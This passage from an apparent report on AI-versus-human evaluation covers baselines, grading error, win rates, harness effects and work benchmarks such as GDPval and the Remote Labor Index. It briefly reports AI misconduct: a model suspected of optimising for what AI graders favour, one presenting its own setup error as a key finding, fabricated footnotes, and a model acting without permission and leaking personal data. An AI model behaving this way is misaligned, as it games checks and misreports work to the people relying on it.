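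The best result in a sample also depends on the sample's size. On average, the better of two randomly chosen experts is at the 67th percentile of experts, the best of ten is at the 91st, and the best of 100 is at the 99th. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI with experts at designing research experiments, recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best human attempt as its baseline. This is a demanding standard, but if only two people tried a task, the better attempt may be well short of what the best specialist could do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* uses the 99th percentile for its highest profile partly because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

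*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test of unfamiliar environments, uses a median human baseline rather than the best human performance. Ten members of the public try each environment. For each level, the baseline is the upper-median performer among those who complete it, ranked by fewest actions. With four or five completions, that is the person in third place. This prevents one unusually good player from setting the baseline, but excluding people who failed still makes it more demanding than the median of all ten.

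### Faults in published baselines

Many published baselines do not measure any of these comparators well. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found three recurring faults: small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and no margins of error.

Similar problems affected earlier "superhuman" results. After AI systems overtook the human baselines on SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two popular tests of language understanding, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where those baselines came from. On most of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, the systems answered every question in the test, while people answered only some. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100, about 3% of the total.

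People scored 89.0% on BoolQ, and five leading systems scored between 90.5% and 92.4%. The human score is based on only 100 questions, so its margin of error is about six percentage points either way at 95% confidence. The results therefore don't establish that any of the five systems was better than people.

The baselines also mixed individual performance with group performance. One SuperGLUE task used the average of individual scores, while most used the majority vote of several people. If each of five people answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. An AI that scores 90% would therefore beat the typical member of that group but not the group's majority vote.

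Some of the official answers were wrong, too. One passage calls shower gel an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key marks "true" for whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. A careful reader loses a point on that question, while a trained system may have learned patterns in the data that happen to match the key.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support the claims of superhuman performance, but did not show that people were better either. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so this conclusion can't be used to judge current systems. The paper's recommendations still apply, especially publishing each person's answers so that others can recalculate the baseline for the average person, the best person or the majority.

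Low pay and too little time can also make people look worse than they are. Pay for the SuperGLUE baselines ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour where the builders disclosed it. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay contributed to poor scores, though they didn't test this. *TasteVal* paid its experts to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field before they started. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered $150 per person and a $10,000 prize pool, which gave people a reason to try hard. But the teams had only four and a half hours, or less than 12 minutes per question, for mathematics problems that can challenge even Fields Medal winners.

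A time limit is reasonable if the claim is about speed or cost. If it is about the quality of work, testers should give people as long as they would take in their jobs and report the time separately.

Giving people and AI the same tools is fair, but it can change what the test measures. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives the example of a memory test on historical events, which becomes a test of searching if the AI can look up the answers. For paid work, the natural rule is to allow whatever tools a professional would normally use, which now often include AI.

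### People who use AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If that gain applied equally to every task in the worked example, giving the median person AI would reduce the share of tasks on which the AI outperforms them from 93% to about 83%.

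People using an AI often do worse than the AI alone because they override good answers or accept bad ones, even though they could always match it by handing in its work unchanged. In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, people and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. A person using AI can therefore be easier to beat than the AI itself. The results varied widely between studies, and AI agents did most of the searching for studies and data extraction, with only small checks by people. The studies also had to be peer-reviewed, so many probably used models well behind today's.

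People may still add a lot on longer and less clearly specified work. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026) tested how well models build AI agents for businesses, and compared Claude Opus 4.8 with people who could use the same model as an assistant. Two people attempted each of seven tasks. Opus 4.8 alone scored higher than the weaker person on four tasks, higher than the average of the two on three, and higher than the stronger person on one. The share of tasks on which it exceeded human performance is therefore 57%, 43% or 14%, depending on which comparison is used.

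Two people per task is too few to represent professionals in general, and the AI's scores come only from attempts that produced a working agent. But the people drew out 83% of the simulated customer's requirements, compared with 65% for the best model, Claude Opus 5, which suggests that they contributed skill in finding out what the customer needed.

As more people work with AI, the human baseline may need to include people who use it. Morris and colleagues suggest that this may depend on the task. They would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, go further and argue that the field should mainly evaluate teams of people and AI. They worry that contests between AI and people encourage developers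 to replace workers, and that these contests neglect skills such as asking good questions or helping a partner learn.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal costs more. They would keep tests of AI alone for quick screening, use simulated human partners for early work on collaboration, and save tests with real people for systems close to deployment. But a team's score doesn't show whether the AI exceeds human performance, because some of the team's performance comes from the AI. Trends are also hard to interpret when the people in the comparison improve along with the AI. If better models improve people's performance as much as their own, the share of tasks on which AI outperforms people who use AI could stay at 50% for years, while the share on which it outperforms unaided people approaches 100%.

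People working without AI, tested on a fixed set of tasks at a stated date, are therefore the better comparison for a claim that AI exceeds human ability. An employer deciding whether to keep a person involved needs to compare AI alone with people who use current AI, and to repeat the comparison as models improve.

The unaided baseline is getting harder to collect. In August 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, began a study of how AI affects software developers' productivity, in which developers had to do some of their work without AI. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to give up AI, and METR concluded that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026). People who still agree to work unaided may differ from the rest of their profession, and those who have relied on AI for years may have lost some skill. A baseline from before AI was in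 common use would avoid both problems, but only for tasks that someone recorded at the time.

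## Scoring the comparison and computing the share

Once evaluators have chosen the tasks and the people, they compute the share in five steps. They run the AI and the people under conditions they wrote down in advance, have someone grade the work without knowing who produced it, apply the win condition to each task, add up the weights of the tasks the AI won, and estimate the uncertainty. The arithmetic is easy, but the grading, the number of attempts, and the software that connects the model to the test cause most of the problems.

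### Grading the work

Graders can recognize the AI's work even with names removed if it always uses the same layout or phrasing. Testers should put both pieces of work in the same format, show them in random order, and afterward ask the graders to guess which was the AI's. If the graders guess right much more than half the time, their grades may partly reflect their opinions of AI.

In a blind preference test, such as GDPval, the grader compares the pieces and picks the better one. This catches faults that nobody thought to list, but a hurried grader may favor work that looks good. With a rubric, the grader marks each piece against a list of criteria. The grades are easier to check, but work earns no credit for anything outside the list. A pass standard records only whether the work meets a set requirement, such as satisfying every criterion.

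The methods can give different results for the same work. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on AA-Briefcase, a set of multi-week office projects. The model got higher rubric scores than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and graders also preferred its analysis, but they liked its presentation less. Its overall Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, was about 90 points higher than its predecessor's. On the usual Elo scale, graders would prefer the newer model's work about 63% of the time. These ratings can't be used to compare either model with people unless people's work is rated too.

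A pass standard that requires every criterion to be met can make good work look bad. If a task has ten criteria and an AI meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others, its average rubric score is 95%, but it meets all ten only 60% of the time. GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of its attempts at GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over professional documents. It may still have met most of the criteria on most attempts, and people might pass no more often under the same rule. A strict standard is right for some work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark that gives a zero on its main measure for a material factual error, such as an invented citation, and a client would probably be at least as strict.

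The win rate also depends on how the evaluator counts ties. Suppose graders compare 100 pairs and prefer the AI's work in 45, the person's in 30, and neither in 25. The AI's win rate is 45% if ties count as losses, 57.5% if each counts as half a win, 60% if they are dropped, and 70% if they count as wins. The 70% figure means that AI matched or beat people, but people also matched or beat AI in 55% of the same comparisons. Publishing wins, ties and losses separately lets readers apply the rule that fits the claim.

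### Why a win rate is not a share

A 50% win rate can mean that the AI always wins on half the tasks, or that it wins half the time on every task. The most common misreading of these results is to treat the win rate as the share of tasks on which the AI is better, which is correct only in the first case. In that case, a manager could give the AI the tasks it wins and keep people on the rest. If the AI and people are evenly matched on every task, dividing the work this way wouldn't help.

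Only repeated attempts can tell these cases apart. Here are two attempts by each side at four tasks, with the same AI in both cases:

| Task | AI's scores | People's scores, case A | People's scores, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 80 | 70, 70 | 70, 90 |
| 2 | 80, 80 | 70, 70 | 70, 90 |
| 3 | 80, 80 | 90, 90 | 90, 70 |
| 4 | 80, 80 | 90, 90 | 90, 70 |

A study that collected only the first human attempt would get the same data in both cases, with two wins and two losses for the AI. Running the AI more times wouldn't help, because it scores 80 every time. With the second human attempt included, the AI in case A wins every comparison on tasks 1 and 2 and none on the others, so its share is 50%. In case B, it wins half the comparisons on each task, so it isn't ahead on any of them. If the AI's scores had varied instead of the human scores, the study would have needed more AI attempts.

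Two human attempts per task are too few in practice. If people are equally likely to score 70 or 90 on a task and the AI scores in between, two people will both beat it or both lose to it half the time, and the task will look one-sided. With five people, this happens only one time in 16. But human attempts are expensive, and a test with only one per task can give a win rate but not a share.

### Margins of error

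Suppose an AI meets the win condition on 99 of 240 tasks, or 41.3%. If the tasks are a random sample with equal weights, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.413 × 0.587 / 240) = 0.062

or about six percentage points. The share in the whole population is therefore probably between 35% and 47%. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks.

Extra attempts at the same tasks reduce the margin of error less than extra tasks do. Ten attempts at each of 24 tasks give 240 results, but if the AI wins all ten attempts or loses all ten on each task, the margin is 20 points, the same as for one attempt at each. Unequal weights also widen the margin. If 12 of the 240 tasks carry half of the total weight, the margin is roughly 14 points, about the same as for 46 equally weighted tasks.

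Comparing two AIs on the same tasks is more precise than their separate margins suggest. Suppose one AI wins 20 tasks that the other loses, and loses five that the other wins. Its lead is 15 tasks out of 240, or 6.3 percentage points, with a margin of about four points. The lead is therefore probably real, even though each AI's own share has a margin of about six points.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

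These margins assume that the grader is always right. A grader's sensitivity is the chance that it credits a real success, and its specificity is the chance that it rejects a real failure. The observed share is made up of real successes that the grader credits and failures that it credits by mistake:

observed = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

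true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, which statisticians published in 1978, to tests graded by a language model. The formula works equally well for human graders.

If the grader is right 95% of the time about both successes and failures, an observed share of 41.3% implies a true share of (0.413 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 40%. The correction is small because this grader's mistakes nearly cancel out when the true share is close to half. The mistakes shift results toward 50%, so an AI that succeeded at everything would score only 95%.

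With the same grader, a low score is meaningless. Correcting an observed score of 2.5% (six tasks out of 240) gives −2.8%, which is impossible. If an AI failed all 240 tasks, the grader would still credit it with about 12, so six credited tasks are no evidence that the AI succeeded at any. If the grader's specificity were 99%, the corrected score would be 1.6%. Measuring the first few percent of progress therefore requires a grader that almost never accepts a failure.

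To estimate the two error rates, evaluators ask trusted people to regrade some of the work. The limited size of this calibration set adds uncertainty. Even if evaluators knew the error rates exactly, dividing by 0.90 would widen the margin from about six points to about seven. With 100 real successes and 100 real failures in the calibration set, the margin on the corrected 40% is about eight points. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the grader accepts 30% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, and the observed score is 30%. Even with unlimited test questions, evaluators would need about 200 calibration examples to get an interval narrower than ten points from end to end.

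An AI grader that favors AI work has low specificity in comparisons with people. Suppose an AI is truly better than people on 40% of tasks. The grader recognizes 98% of those wins, but it also prefers the AI's work on 20% of the tasks where the person did better. The observed share is then 51%, which wrongly suggests that the AI is better on most tasks. Models may also learn to produce work that such graders favor. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra aims for what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

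A grader's error rates measured on one model may not hold for another. Suppose two models each succeed on half of the tasks, and the grader passes 95% of each model's successes. If the grader also passes 5% of the first model's failures but 15% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more persuasively, the observed scores are 50% and 55%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead. It therefore says evaluators should justify using the same calibration set for several models.

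### The test setup and ARC-AGI-3

The test setup can change a result much more than any of these errors. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results that thezvi quotes from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. Readers need to know how the test compares AI with people to interpret either score.

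ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple puzzle games with several levels each. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. What counts is how many actions a player needs. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a system for playing the games, gives the official formula for a level:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took, and h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among people who finished the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that doesn't finish scores zero. Later levels count for more, with the fifth weighted five times as much as the first. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted fraction of its levels that the AI finished.

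The total is an average of efficiency scores, not the share of levels on which AI beats people. An AI can score 100% even if it does worse than the baseline on the hardest level. In a five-level game, an AI with the maximum of 115% on each of the first four levels needs only 70% on the last to total 100%, a score it would get with about 20% more actions than the baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98.6% with the adapted setup and maximum reasoning effort, and used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels.

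The baseline leaves out the many people who failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 human plays of the 25 public games, and people finished the whole game in only 145 of them (42%). ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% under the official formula. A forum critic, momom2, puts the figure at roughly 40% to 80% in *momom2's shortform*.

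The critic objects to ARC Prize's launch claim that humans could solve 100% of the games while AI scored below 1%. The complaint is fair because the first figure records whether anyone could finish, while the second measures efficiency. On a common scale, the comparison would have been about 48% against 0.5%, which is still a huge gap. That gap has since reversed, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 70.3% on the standard setup. This is below the baseline but well above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, although that estimate comes from the public games and ARC Prize uses other games for official scores.

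The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes the history when it gets too long. OpenAI found in July that these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Before the changes, the official software deleted the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record filled up.

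According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defends a standard setup as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with a minimal setup. OpenAI responds that its customers use models with these memory features on. For a comparison with people, the adapted setup seems closer to equal treatment, because a human player also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago.

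The case is weaker for software that someone designs around the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one such setup, which researchers developed using three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game and 0% on another. The people who wrote the software deserve some of the credit for the 97.1%. Giving the AI extra tools also changes the comparison. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs, while the human testers had worked without even a scratch pad.

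Whichever setup evaluators choose, they should use it throughout a comparison. A change of setup accounts for a large part of the apparent 92-point gain in ARC Prize's *Results*, from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. The first score comes from the older official software, and the second matches GPT-6 Astra's result with the adapted setup. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on the 99.95% score.

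### Attempts, cost limits and leaks

Evaluators can score an AI on its best attempt at each task, on its average across attempts, or on whether every attempt succeeds. If an AI has a 50% chance of solving each task on each try, it will solve 94% of them at least once in four tries, but only 3% of them five times in a row.

Some published scores count a task as passed if any attempt succeeds, and others only if every attempt does. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of analyzing compiled programs. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet test correctly on all five attempts. If the attempts at each task are independent, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on single attempts could be as low as 70%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's could be as high as 91%. GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore be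 the more reliable model on its test, despite its much lower score.

Counting the best attempt is reasonable when the user can easily recognize success, for example by running a program to see if it works. A client who gets four legal memos and can't tell which is right may not benefit from the best one. In either case, the people should get as many attempts as the AI.

Cost limits can turn slow successes into failures. The official ARC-AGI-3 runs stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, because a full run of an expensive model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The organizers call the effect on scores negligible, which is true for the level itself because finishing at the limit earns only 4%. But the model also loses its chance at the later levels, which count for more and which it might have played better.

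A claim that AI is better and cheaper than people requires cost figures for both. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted plus $5 for each game completed. AI costs are falling fast, though, and GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score cost $4,100 in total.

If test items leak into a model's training data, the model may reproduce answers that a person has to work out. In the earlier example, suppose that 24 of the 240 tasks had leaked and the AI won all of them. Excluding those tasks leaves the AI with 75 wins out of 216 and lowers its share from 41.3% to 34.7%.

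Leaks are hard to prove from outside, but a model's reasoning sometimes shows signs of one. On an earlier ARC test, the organizers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without naming the test or explaining that each number stood for a color. The model still used the correct colors in its reasoning. It had almost certainly seen ARC data, but that data could have come from the public examples, so this doesn't prove that private test items had leaked. For ARC-AGI-3, the organizers made only 25 of the 135 games public and built the private ones to differ from them.

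### Missing runs

Some runs produce no result. If the AI caused the failure, for example by using up its budget, the task counts as a loss. If the testers' equipment failed, the result is missing, and the testers should calculate the AI's share in the best and worst cases. Suppose a test has 240 tasks, a server fault wipes out the results for 20, and the AI wins 99 of the other 220. Its share of those 220 is 45%, but its share of all 240 could be anywhere from 41.3%, if it would have lost all the missing ones, to 49.6%, if it would have won them all.

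Missing runs can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. According to IBTimes UK, Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Fable's score on the whole test could vary by 9/122, or 7.4 points, depending on whether it got zero or full marks on those nine tasks.

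That range is wider than Astra's lead, but the missing tasks still might not be enough to reverse the lead. If Fable's average on the 113 tasks is s, full marks on the other nine would raise its score by (1 − s) × 7.4 points. This exceeds Astra's 5.5-point lead only if s is below about 25%. Comparing the models on the 113 tasks that both completed would be simpler, but the result would apply only to tasks like those.

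### What a report must state

For outsiders to be able to check a share, the report that presents it must state:

- the population of tasks, how the evaluators drew the sample, how many tasks it has, their weights, and what they left out
- who the human participants were, how many attempted each task, and what pay, time, tools and instructions they had
- the exact model, the date, the reasoning effort, the tools, and what the setup let the model remember
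- how many attempts each side made, and whether the result uses the average, the best or all of them
- the limits on time, actions and money, and what each side's attempts cost
- the win condition, with separate figures for wins, ties and losses
- whether the graders were people or AI, whether they knew whose work they were grading, and how often they were wrong about successes and about failures
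- the share before and after correcting for grader error, with the size of the calibration set and whether it covered each model separately
- the margin of error, and whether it includes uncertainty about the grader as well as the choice of tasks
- which tasks were public before the test, and what the evaluators did to look for leaks
- how many runs are missing, why, and the best- and worst-case shares
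- the results for each task and attempt, or at least a way for an independent auditor to see them if the tasks have to stay private

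## What tests built from paid work show

Tests built from paid work are the closest match to most public claims about AI and jobs, but their results differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, yet it completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. Since the model is the same, the gap must come from the tests and how evaluators ran them.

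### GDPval

GDPval's full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of its 44 occupations. The professionals who wrote them had 14 years of experience on average, and a task takes an expert about seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a GDPval task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a client. The model gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and returns an Excel file.

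For the original results, Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three professionals compared each attempt with the human's work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, yet two graders agreed only 71% of the time, so many of the calls were close or a matter of taste. The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

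GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, won or tied 13.7% of comparisons. The best model in the September 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). A cheaper version of GPT-5.2 won or tied 71%, but won only 50% outright. GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% that spring.

In 2025, Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they didn't fully follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Some of these faults were easy to fix. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work and look at its own pages as images, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

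GDPval also gets slightly easier as it ages. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the public tasks assume a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier now that the period is over and others have written about it.

The longer projects in GDPval v2 come from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made its 6.2-point gain on the test while generating 22% less text, and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than its predecessor. OpenAI's models therefore still seem to be improving at long assignments, but outsiders can't rerun the test because it is internal.

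### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 longer projects, most of which clients had already paid for. They came mainly from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. Each project includes a brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the freelancer delivered. The average project took 28.9 hours, but half took 11.5 hours or less. One of the longer projects, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations showing their features, took 60 hours.

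The human baseline is a working freelancer, probably not an elite one. The projects cost $633 on average, or about $22 per hour of work.

Graders compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and put the AI's work in one of three categories: work that a reasonable client would reject, work that the client would accept and that meets the brief as well as the freelancer's, or work that is also better overall. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects in the last two categories. Despite its name, it measures capability, with all projects weighted equally and ties counted as wins. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy a rubric's items and still fall short of professional standards.

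The original study reports that graders agreed more than 94% of the time. This is weak evidence that its grading was more reliable than GDPval's, where agreement was 71%, because almost all the AI work in the study failed. If two graders each accepted 2.5% of the work at random, they would agree 95% of the time. Now that models succeed more often, the graders' reliability needs measuring again.

The selection of projects probably raises the score in some ways and lowers it in others. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs conversation with other people, which would probably have been hard for AI. They also left out back-end programming, because graders couldn't easily inspect it in a web browser, and programming is one of the things AI does best. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leans heavily toward design, video, audio and other work that someone can judge by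 looking or listening.

In October 2025, the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 4% by February 2026. In July, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The graders had assessed only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model. It had succeeded on 35 of them, so its rate on the full set could have been from 14.6% to 23.8%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, which would match 38 successes out of 240.

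Better models explain only part of this rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had only one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the test with the company Scale AI, later extended the time limit and installed more programs. For the July results, it also used coding tools that developers work with every day and let the agents operate graphical software.

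The latest increase in scores is the largest. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports a score of 41.3% for that model, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Sampling error can't explain a 20-point lead. Fable 5.2 matches or beats the freelancer on about two projects in five, so the freelancer still does better on most projects.

The automation rate would probably be lower if expensive projects counted for more. Half the projects cost $200 or less, so an AI that completed only those would have an automation rate of 50% but would earn at most $24,000 of the $144,000 on offer, or 17%. Mazeika and colleagues also report "dollars earned", which weights each project by its price and so better reflects economic value.

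AI grading would be cheaper, but it isn't yet accurate enough to rely on. When the Center for AI Safety had AI models grade the July work, the AI graders ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its true score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times its true score. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. A grader had to open the 3D model to notice.

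### APEX-Agents, GDPx and Agents' Last Exam

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give the model all the files it needs and few others. APEX-Agents, a test by Mercor, adds irrelevant files. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and take an expert about two hours on average. In one task, the model has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The folder for that task also contains another client's files and other countries' laws.

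About 90% of the tasks require a text answer, which an AI grader checks against a rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at 30%. Scores are low partly because Mercor used language models to make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham suspect that the test setup also lowered the scores. It gave the models 79 tools to manage, many of which only repackaged software the models already knew how to use.

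According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, one finance task in GDPx has the model work for a fund that is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The model has roughly 2,000 files to search and, by default, eight hours to work. At launch, nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, where the default grading is all or nothing.

The top overall score on GDPx rose from 12% at the start of November 2026 to 19.3% by the end of the month. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with that score and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%.

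Most of that lead comes from one field, alignment, which tests whether the model behaves as its users and developers intend. In results that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% there and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%, largely because Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. The 206 tasks fall into 11 equally weighted fields, so that gap accounts for 2.6 points of Astra's 2.9-point overall lead. On the other ten fields, Astra averages 17.5% and Fable averages 17.1%.

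Safety measures also lower the scores. Some models have filters that block requests about cybersecurity or biology, and a blocked task counts as a failure. Kan and colleagues say it is defensible either to count these tasks as failures, since a customer can't use a model that refuses, or to exclude them, since a refusal reveals little about what the model could do. The results without the affected fields are the better guide to capability.

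Researchers at UC Berkeley built Agents' Last Exam in 2026 to test the prediction that AI agents would outdo humans at almost all jobs by 2026 or 2027. The November results show fast progress from one model to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra's score by 5.2 points, and its runs cost less than a third as much. It also beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task.

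However, these results come from a measure that gives partial credit. An agent that did 60% of every assignment but finished none would score 60%, and an employer would still need someone to finish them all. To test the prediction, evaluators would have to count finished assignments and compare them with what people in those jobs produce.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI took a different approach by testing models on tasks from its own office. It began in February 2026 with three tasks chosen by one of its researchers, Anson Ho. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how each one failed:

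- Claude Code built a working website for an economic model, but many of its predictions differed greatly from those of the original.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, Ho still preferred to start again from scratch.
- ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text of a finished article into a newsletter, but made up the footnotes.

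Ho put the chance that AI would manage each task by the end of the year at 5% to 10%.

In October, Epoch expanded the test to 11 tasks and six models. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

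In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting 65% of the rubric on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. They also warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements first.

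Work that gets a high rubric score can still leave a lot to do. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader would have to check the experiment itself to find out that the main result came from a setup error.

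Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models and graded the work by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did meet Epoch's lower standard for contractors when they analyzed a data center.

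In the research tasks, models repeatedly reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also rated their own work above better work by people, so asking a model to review its own draft may not fix these faults.

A share of zero overstates how far AI is from doing this job, partly because it leaves out a basic chart-making task. Epoch dropped that task before publishing the October results because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on its first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch had kept the task, the share would have been about one in 12.

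Second, Epoch compared the models with a standard, not a human baseline. Ho says he normally gets plenty of comments from colleagues on a draft, so a new employee with one attempt and no feedback might also have scored below 100%. The test is good evidence that these models can't yet work unsupervised at Epoch, but weaker evidence that people beat them on every task. It also covers only one small research organization.

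### Why the scores range from zero to 85%

| Test | Task length | Brief | File types | Bar for success | Filtering against models | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours on average | Complete | Mostly PDFs and office files | At least as good as a professional's work | None reported | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours on average | Complete | Mostly images, video, audio and 3D models | At least as good as a freelancer's work, and acceptable to a client | None reported | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
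| APEX-Agents | 2 hours on average | Clear request among irrelevant files | Mostly text answers | An AI grader's rubric | Tasks made harder for models | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| GDPx | 8-hour limit for the AI | Model must find the facts in a simulated workplace | Varies by field | A pass, all or nothing in finance and law | Yes, in finance and cybersecurity | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
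| Epoch's own work | Varies | What a new employee gets | Charts, reports and web tools | Everything expected of an employee | One task dropped once AI could do it | No tasks (best rubric average about 82%) |

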